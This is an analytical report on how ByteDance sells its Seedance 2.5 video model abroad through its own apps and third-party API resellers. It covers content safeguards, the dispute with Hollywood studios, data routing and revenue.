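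Two sellers of the previous version, Seedance 2.0, describe a similar check. According to Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance* (2026), a guide to its Firefly video tools, customers can't use a picture or video of a real human face as a reference. Adobe presents this as a rule for its Seedance models, which suggests that the rule came from ByteDance. APIYI reports that an anti-deepfake filter in the model blocks pictures of faces.

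Adobe and APIYI are very different businesses, so the fact that both have the same restriction is good evidence that ByteDance imposes it on API customers generally. Cloudflare's description indicates that it still applies to Seedance 2.5. None of the three companies gives an error rate, so it isn't clear how often the filter misses a real face or blocks an invented one.

Cloudflare has a setting for watermarking the finished video, but it is off unless the developer turns it on. Vercel lists no such setting. Cloudflare's setting probably controls a visible mark, which customers such as advertisers wouldn't want across the picture. ByteDance may add an invisible watermark whatever the customer chooses. The Batch listed one among the general features of Seedance 2.0, but neither Cloudflare nor Vercel mentions one for 2.5.

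Neither seller mentions a filter for copyrighted characters. ByteDance may still run one on its servers without the sellers documenting it, since they have little reason to describe a filter that developers can't adjust. Cloudflare might not have mentioned the face check on its page if the check had no related setting.

| Protection | ByteDance's apps | API sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Check for real faces in uploads | CapCut, with Seedance 2.0 | Cloudflare, with 2.5; Adobe and APIYI, with 2.0 |
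| Block on copyrighted characters | CapCut, with 2.0; Dreamina, with 2.5 | No mention by Cloudflare or Vercel |
| Visible mark | Dreamina | Optional at Cloudflare, off by default; no setting at Vercel |
| Invisible watermark | Dreamina | No mention by Cloudflare or Vercel |
| Content Credentials | Dreamina | No mention by Cloudflare or Vercel |
| Minimum age for Seedance 2.5 | Over 16 on Dreamina | No mention by Cloudflare or Vercel |

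### The studios' complaints

The dispute began within days of Seedance 2.0's release, after someone used it to make a fight scene between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. On 12 February 2026 the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, accused ByteDance of using American works without permission "on a massive scale", according to TheWrap's *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist*. Disney then sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, and Paramount, Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony sent their own within a week.

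ByteDance replied on 16 February that it respected intellectual property and was strengthening its safeguards against unauthorised use "by users". The studios denied that users were to blame. Wayne Smith, a legal executive at Warner Bros., wrote the next day that Seedance came "pre-loaded" with the studio's characters and called this "a deliberate design choice by ByteDance" (TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Condemns ByteDance AI Videos of DC Superheroes, ‘Game of Thrones’*). Netflix threatened an immediate lawsuit.

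On 20 February the MPA sent its own cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI company. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported that ByteDance had until 27 February to explain in writing what it had done. In a passage quoted by the news site ArcaMax, the MPA said that ByteDance had trained the model on MPA members' works without consent and "released its service without guardrails". Better filters could address only the complaint about guardrails.

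In March, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch told ByteDance to shut down Seedance 2.0 and called its promises of better safeguards a "delay tactic" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'*). But the European Commission's intellectual property helpdesk (2026) noted on 6 March that no significant lawsuit had followed.

ByteDance and the MPA announced a copyright agreement on 17 August, ten days after the Seedance 2.5 API opened. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) reported that they had agreed to strengthen safeguards on Seedance and on Seedream, ByteDance's image model. The announcement, much of which appears in Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), credits Seedance 2.5 with "continued advances in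 IP protections". This praise carries some weight because the MPA had been ByteDance's accuser six months earlier.

ByteDance and the MPA haven't published the terms of their agreement or described the safeguards. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* points out that the agreement is neither a licence nor a settlement, and seems to cover Seedance's output more than its training data.

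No studio appears to have sued ByteDance over Seedance by early December 2026. The agreement may be one reason, but there is no public sign that the studios gave up the right to sue. Disney has sued other AI companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it and NBCUniversal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 and later joined Warner Bros. Discovery in a case against MiniMax.

### Do the complaints cover other sellers?

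Netflix came closest to complaining about resale. It demanded that ByteDance "revoke third-party access" to Seedance, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Slams ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 as a ‘High-Speed Piracy Engine’*. TheWrap doesn't explain the phrase, but the most natural reading includes outside companies that use or sell the model. Netflix also complained that BytePlus had used an official social media account to promote videos based on the Netflix series *Bridgerton*.

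Warner Bros. Discovery may also have raised the subject. Particle.news' *Hollywood Escalates Against ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 as Netflix Threatens Immediate Lawsuit* lists "third-party licensing" among the company's demands, but it is an aggregator's summary and so weaker evidence.

ByteDance opened the Seedance 2.0 API to customers abroad in April and the 2.5 API in August, the opposite of what Netflix had asked.

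It isn't clear whether the August agreement covers those customers. The announcement names TikTok, its American joint venture, CapCut and Dreamina "among others", which could include BytePlus and the platforms it supplies. ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, also spoke of "a variety of products and platforms". The answer depends on whether ByteDance made commitments about the models themselves, which should apply wherever the models are sold, or only about its own apps, which may not extend to other companies' platforms.

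No studio is reported to have sent a complaint to a company that resells Seedance. Studios would have a practical reason to consider it, because Chinese defendants are hard to bring to court, while Vercel and Cloudflare would be much easier to reach. Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) describes the studios as still trying to deliver their complaint to MiniMax and two other companies based in China and Singapore. But the studios sued no American seller in that case, and Wizstar and DomoAI still added MiniMax's H3 alongside Seedance 2.5 despite the lawsuit.

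Some sellers restrict resale in their own contracts. Atlas Cloud, which said before the launch that its Seedance 2.5 service would run through BytePlus, forbids customers to resell access as a "thin wrapper", a product that adds little to the model. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) also bars them from exposing the API directly to their users. These rules protect Atlas Cloud from competition, but they also limit how many companies come between ByteDance and the person making the video.

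Contracts can also shift responsibility away from the seller. GMI Cloud, a gateway that isn't known to sell Seedance 2.5, says in its terms that it doesn't control what its customers generate and has no duty to monitor it. Terms like these leave the model's developer and the customer to prevent misuse. On Vercel, use of Seedance 2.5 is subject to ByteDance's terms, so customers take on obligations to ByteDance even if they have never opened an account there. Neither Vercel nor Cloudflare says on its page for the model who would pay if a studio sued over a customer's video.

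### How much control ByteDance keeps

ByteDance keeps much of the control over how people use Seedance 2.5, even though many companies sell it. It can tighten a filter on its servers and change what every platform's customers can make that same day. It can also cut off a seller that breaks its rules. A company that publishes its model's weights loses most of that power, because others can then run the model themselves.

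BytePlus has a commercial reason not to filter too strictly, however. It earns nothing from a request it refuses, and sellers lose business when a filter wrongly blocks a customer's work.

Having many sellers probably weakens enforcement against individual users more than it weakens the filters. When Cloudflare sends a request with its own credentials, ByteDance may know only that it came from Cloudflare. ByteDance can refuse the request, but Cloudflare has to find the customer and close the account. A ban there doesn't apply at other sellers. On OiiOii AI, software agents write the prompts, so the text that reaches ByteDance may not be the user's own.

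Videos made through other companies' platforms may also be harder to trace to Seedance. In February the MPA relied on clips that people had "publicly attributed to Seedance", according to Axios. A clip bought through an API may have no visible mark, and whoever posts it may not name the model. An invisible watermark would still let ByteDance recognise the clip, so it matters whether videos sold through other companies also carry the watermark promised on Dreamina.

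### Where prompts and files go

ByteDance can still receive files from customers who use another company's platform. Adobe tells users that it sends their prompts and reference files to the model's provider, and asks them to accept a notice before they generate their first video. Adobe promises not to train AI models on customers' content, but that promise covers only Adobe.

The files can be sensitive, such as pictures of an unreleased product or a recording of an actor's voice, so some customers don't want the provider to keep them. Vercel says that zero data retention is "not currently available" for Seedance 2.5. It doesn't say how long ByteDance keeps the material and refers customers to ByteDance's privacy policies.

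For customers whose seller buys from BytePlus, the processing probably takes place in Malaysia. *BytePlus*, a guide by the gateway Opper, lists Malaysia as the place where BytePlus runs its models. It adds that BytePlus also serves some of its text and image models from Ireland, but doesn't mention Seedance. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, publishes a security certificate for BytePlus that includes ModelArk and covers data centres in Hong Kong, Indonesia and Malaysia. The certificate is evidence about security at those sites, but it doesn't commit BytePlus to keeping a particular customer's video in one of them.

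Vercel's Regional Hosting doesn't change this for a European customer, because Vercel still has to pass the request to ByteDance.

The choice of seller can also determine which country a user's files go to. APIYI's prices suggest that it buys from Volcano Engine. If it does, its customers' prompts and reference files probably go to mainland China. The same request sent through a seller supplied by BytePlus would probably go to Malaysia.

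## What the cases show about ByteDance's route to customers abroad

ByteDance sells Seedance 2.5 abroad by subscription in its own apps, Dreamina and the video editor CapCut. It also sells the model through BytePlus to businesses, many of which resell it. At launch, ByteDance's apps offered the model in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America but not in the United States, where companies such as Vercel were selling it a week later.

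### Where ByteDance sold the model itself

CapCut's launch notice lists the same markets as Dreamina's. ByteDance was selling its new image model to American subscribers that day, so it probably held back the video model from them on purpose. It gave no reason, but the likely one is its dispute with Hollywood, since ByteDance and the MPA didn't announce their agreement until 17 August.

Africa, Canada and Australia don't appear in the notices either. Paying users in parts of Africa had been able to use Seedance 2.0 since March, according to CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026).

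In its press release of 3 August, Dreamina (2026) warned that availability "may vary by market". Its price page shows that Americans did eventually get the model on Dreamina. The page offers them a monthly plan and lists the credits that Seedance 2.5 uses, but it is undated, so it isn't clear how long they had to wait.

The cost of a Dreamina subscription depends heavily on the offer. The American monthly plan costs $15 after an introductory month at $0.29. Under a launch offer in August, new subscribers who bought a qualifying annual membership paid from $0.097 a second for Seedance 2.5 and from $0.066 for 2.0. Dreamina didn't give a resolution for these rates, and "from" suggests they are the lowest available. The $0.097 rate is less than the $0.103 a second that BytePlus charges businesses at 480p.

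Dreamina also promised to match the price of qualifying comparable plans. ByteDance was therefore competing for subscribers with companies that BytePlus supplied.

### How much sooner than Seedance 2.0?

The API opened to customers abroad seven days after Seedance 2.5 launched in China, compared with 61 days for Seedance 2.0.

| Step | Seedance 2.0 | Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed testing | From 7 February | By 23 June |
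| Launch in China | 12 February | 31 July |
| API prices public | Early March | By 2 August |
| ByteDance's apps abroad | By 25 March | In the week after 31 July |
| ByteDance's apps in the United States | 7 April | After 31 July, date unknown |
| API for businesses in China | 2 April, with restrictions | 7 August |
| API abroad | 14 April | 7 August |

The improvement looks smaller when measured from the start of closed testing. 钛媒体 reports that testing of Seedance 2.0 began on 7 February, 66 days before BytePlus opened the API. Some business customers were already testing Seedance 2.5 when ByteDance announced it on 23 June, 45 days before its API opened, so ByteDance saved three weeks at most. Much of the shorter gap between launch and API access comes from launching the new model later, when the API was nearly ready.

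Some companies abroad also got Seedance 2.0 before 14 April. The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries* reported that BytePlus was selling it to businesses in more than 100 countries, but not in the United States. The article is undated, but it probably predates CapCut's American launch on 7 April, because it describes the model's arrival in the US as uncertain. Two sellers also issued press releases before the general opening. Hypereal AI's *How to Use Seedance 2.0 API* (2026) is dated 8 April, and fal (2026), a gateway in San Francisco, announced the model on 11 April.

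According to The Decoder, ByteDance delayed the release of Seedance 2.0 abroad because of the studios' complaints. BytePlus then added filters for copyrighted content, banned realistic human faces as source material and offered a library of more than 10,000 virtual people. These protections were already in place when Seedance 2.5 arrived.

In China, ByteDance also priced out most businesses. During the closed test, a company had to commit to spending 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, according to Wallstreetcn's *Seedance 2.0 Officially Opens with 120 Trillion Tokens as a Base* (2026). When ByteDance dropped that condition on 2 April, new customers still had to pay a deposit of about 1 million yuan and could run only 10 jobs at once. The full service, with higher limits and licensed likenesses of real people, still required a 10-million-yuan annual contract, according to Cheng's *How Seedance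 put ByteDance back in the AI race*.

The faster API release removed most of the head start that ByteDance's own apps had. CapCut offered Seedance 2.0 abroad at least 20 days before BytePlus opened its API to everyone. Dreamina's head start with Seedance 2.5 was at most a week. Dreamina spread the release over that week, so some subscribers may have got the model no earlier than Vercel's customers.

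### Why it spread in a day

Three things could explain the number of sellers on 7 August. ByteDance may have recruited them as partners, any newly opened API may spread that fast, or the sellers may have been serving customers whom ByteDance's apps couldn't reach. The open API best explains the speed. Recruitment helps explain why a few sellers got special treatment, and the limited reach of ByteDance's apps helps explain why some customers needed a seller at all.

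If ByteDance had planned the spread through partners, we would expect it to have given favoured sellers the model earlier or on better terms. There is some evidence that it did. DoNews reported a plan to give Pika access a week early, and BytePlus and Pika later ran a joint discount. Higgsfield had its own version of Seedance 2.0. In October, ByteDance gave 20 studios and directors around the world early access to the 4K version, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026).

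But Higgsfield may have been slower than much smaller companies to offer Seedance 2.5. On 10 August, 钛媒体's *字节 Seedance 爆火背后，藏着一只 50 亿美元的独角兽* quoted a Higgsfield advertisement that promised new members seven days of unlimited use once the model arrived, but the article also described the model as already available there. If the advertisement was current, Higgsfield, one of ByteDance's closest partners, was at least three days behind OiiOii AI and Wizstar, neither of which claims any partnership.

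ByteDance wanted Seedance to spread. Cheng reports that Seedance 2.0 ranked second in the world by market share, behind Google's Veo, and that Volcano Engine wanted first place by the end of the year. That goal is a good reason to sell to anyone who can pay, which doesn't require choosing partners.

If any public API spreads this quickly, sellers should appear within days of its opening, whether or not they have ties to ByteDance, and rival models should spread the same way. MiniMax's H3 did reach several of the same sites at about the same time, but the comparison is imperfect because MiniMax released H3's weights, so sellers could run it themselves.

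Seedance 2.0 is a better test, because ByteDance was the supplier in both cases and demand was strong before the API opened. In February, the model was available only in mainland China. Lu reported in *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes viral as foreign users seek access* that some people claimed to have made more than $8,000 in two days by selling accounts and credits for the Chinese apps. Wallstreetcn describes companies in China pooling money to meet the minimum spend and privately reselling their access. Would-be sellers and customers already existed, but sellers such as Hypereal AI and fal announced the model only after ByteDance began opening the API in April.

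If the third explanation is right, sellers should do best where ByteDance's apps are missing or hard to use. The United States in August fits this, and so do developers, who need an API, which a Dreamina subscription doesn't replace. Many developers would also rather pay through an account they already have. For example, companies can buy Seedance 2.0 on AWS Marketplace through their Amazon accounts.

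Sellers have made this argument themselves. In April, Atlas Cloud (2026) told developers that Jimeng required Chinese credentials and that buying through official channels took too long, and it promised access with "no regional restrictions". The complaint about Jimeng was already partly out of date, because CapCut had reached the United States two weeks earlier and BytePlus had opened its API.

Gaps in ByteDance's own service don't fully explain why other platforms offered Seedance 2.5. Chinese platforms were among the first to add it, even though people in China could already use it in ByteDance's own apps. Sellers may also still have to follow ByteDance's restrictions. When several platforms announced Seedance 2.0 in early April, they offered it only to users outside the United States, according to the filmmaking site No Film School. If American customers could buy Seedance 2.5 from other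 companies in August, ByteDance probably allowed it.

### How much ByteDance earns abroad

By early November, customers outside China accounted for half of Seedance's revenue, according to TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026). TechNode was relaying a report by the Chinese business publication 36Kr, whose source close to Volcano Engine also said overseas revenue had grown nearly fivefold in six months. 李 (2026), in *Seedance海外收入占比已达50% 腾讯位列Seedance中国区客户前三*, published the same figures that day, also citing a source close to Volcano Engine. The two reports may well rest on the same person, so the second adds little corroboration.

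The fivefold growth probably started from a low base, because the six months began in early May, about three weeks after BytePlus fully opened the Seedance 2.0 API. If revenue in China stayed flat, the overseas share would have risen from one-sixth to a half. If the share instead rose from a third to a half, revenue in China must have grown to two and a half times its May level.

It is also hard to attribute the 50% share to the August rollout, because 钛媒体's August article reports that customers abroad already made up about half of the calls to Seedance 2.0 by the end of June, up from a third. Their share of revenue may differ from their share of calls, since a long clip costs more than a short one. But if the two shares moved together, sales of Seedance 2.5 grew about as fast in China as abroad.

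凤凰网's *Seedance海外收入占比达50%，过去半年增长近5倍* (2026) links the overseas growth to the MPA agreement and to a deal that lets TikTok creators use Disney characters. Both agreements came in August, after the overseas share of calls had reached about half, and 凤凰网 gives no monthly figures that would show a rise afterwards. The agreements may have reassured some customers, but there is little evidence that they drove the growth.

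By comparison, Kuaishou's Kling earns 70% to 75% of its revenue outside China, according to 钛媒体. Seedance's share is lower partly because its Chinese business is so large, with producers of short online dramas buying huge amounts of video. In June, 王 (2026) reported in *单月营收超10亿元，Seedance 2.0撑起火山引擎MaaS狂奔* that Seedance 2.0 was earning more than 1 billion yuan a month, mainly from China and parts of Asia.

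At a press session after the June conference, journalists asked Tan Dai, Volcano Engine's president, about rumours that Seedance earned more than 1 billion yuan a month at a gross margin of 70%. Tan replied that every revenue figure in circulation was wrong and too high, and joked that the finance department kept asking whether he was hiding numbers (钛媒体, *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了*). He didn't give a correct figure, and he had a reason to play down the business, since customers tend to ask for discounts when they think a supplier is very profitable.

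Volcano Engine's revenue target fits a somewhat lower number. Cheng (2026), in *ByteDance raises Volcano Engine’s MaaS revenue target on Seedance 2.0 growth*, reported a 2026 target of 15 billion yuan for selling access to models, ten times the previous year's revenue. Tan told 36Kr that Seedance supplied more than half of this year's revenue from model access. Half of the target, spread over the ten and a half months after the February launch, would be about 700 million yuan a month. This estimate is rough because Seedance's share could be much more than half, and Volcano Engine may miss or beat the target.

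The only estimate of direct sales comes from a strategy employee at a large company, who told 36Kr that Dreamina took in about 140 million yuan in March and 210 to 220 million in April, mostly from Seedance 2.0. "Dreamina" in Cheng's English version probably means Jimeng, since the passage is about users in China who paid to skip the queue. The estimate is therefore little help in judging subscriptions abroad.

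Neither ByteDance nor the press has published BytePlus's revenue, the number of Seedance 2.5 clips made abroad or the share sold through other companies. None of the reports defines the 50% figure, which may include subscriptions to Dreamina and CapCut as well as API sales. It therefore can't show whether ByteDance earns more abroad from its own apps or from sales through other companies.

### Who gains and who carries the risk

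ByteDance earns money on every video token, even when the buyer is a rival. Tencent is among Seedance's three largest customers in China, and Bilibili is in the top ten, according to TechNode. The Decoder describes BytePlus's API for Seedance 2.0 as prepaid, which would protect ByteDance from sellers that don't pay.

Video makers carry most of the risk that a clip won't be usable. *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute film that Higgsfield made with Seedance 2.0, cost $500,000, of which $400,000 went to computing. For the first 22 minutes, the makers generated more than 16,000 clips and used 253 shots, or more than 60 clips for each shot used (钛媒体, *Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？*).

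Companies that sell access to Seedance can grow quickly. Higgsfield's annualised revenue rose from $230 million in January to more than $500 million in June, and its valuation rose from $1.3 billion to $5 billion. Not all of that growth came from Seedance, because Higgsfield also sells Kling, Veo and other models. Its chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, argues that no single lab will win at everything and that depending on one would be a mistake. About 40% of Higgsfield's usage now comes from its own production tools, which customers would lose if they moved to another site.

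A small seller with few tools of its own has much less protection. ByteDance can raise the price it charges the seller, as it did in August, or undercut the seller on Dreamina. How long it could afford to undercut sellers depends on the margin that Tan disputes. BytePlus sold Seedance 2.0 for about $0.15 a second at 720p. At a 70% margin, each second would cost ByteDance less than $0.05 to produce, so Dreamina could still make money at its promotional rate of $0.066. Below a margin of about 56%, it would lose money on each second. This assumes that the promotional rate applies at 720p, which Dreamina doesn't specify.

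ByteDance may also start offering tools that compete with those of the companies selling Seedance. On 20 August, 钛媒体 reported that ByteDance was testing Seedance Studio, a platform where creators can plan a film, generate and revise shots, and produce the finished film. OiiOii AI sells a similar service with its seven agents. The report gives no launch date and doesn't mention users abroad.

A platform that carries several companies' models would still have an advantage with customers who can't afford to use Seedance 2.5 for every shot. 钛媒体 describes a small contractor in Zhengzhou that earns about 500 yuan per finished minute of animated drama. It uses Seedance 2.5 for the shots most likely to impress a client, such as a character's first close-up, and makes the rest with Seedance 2.0 or a cheaper model.
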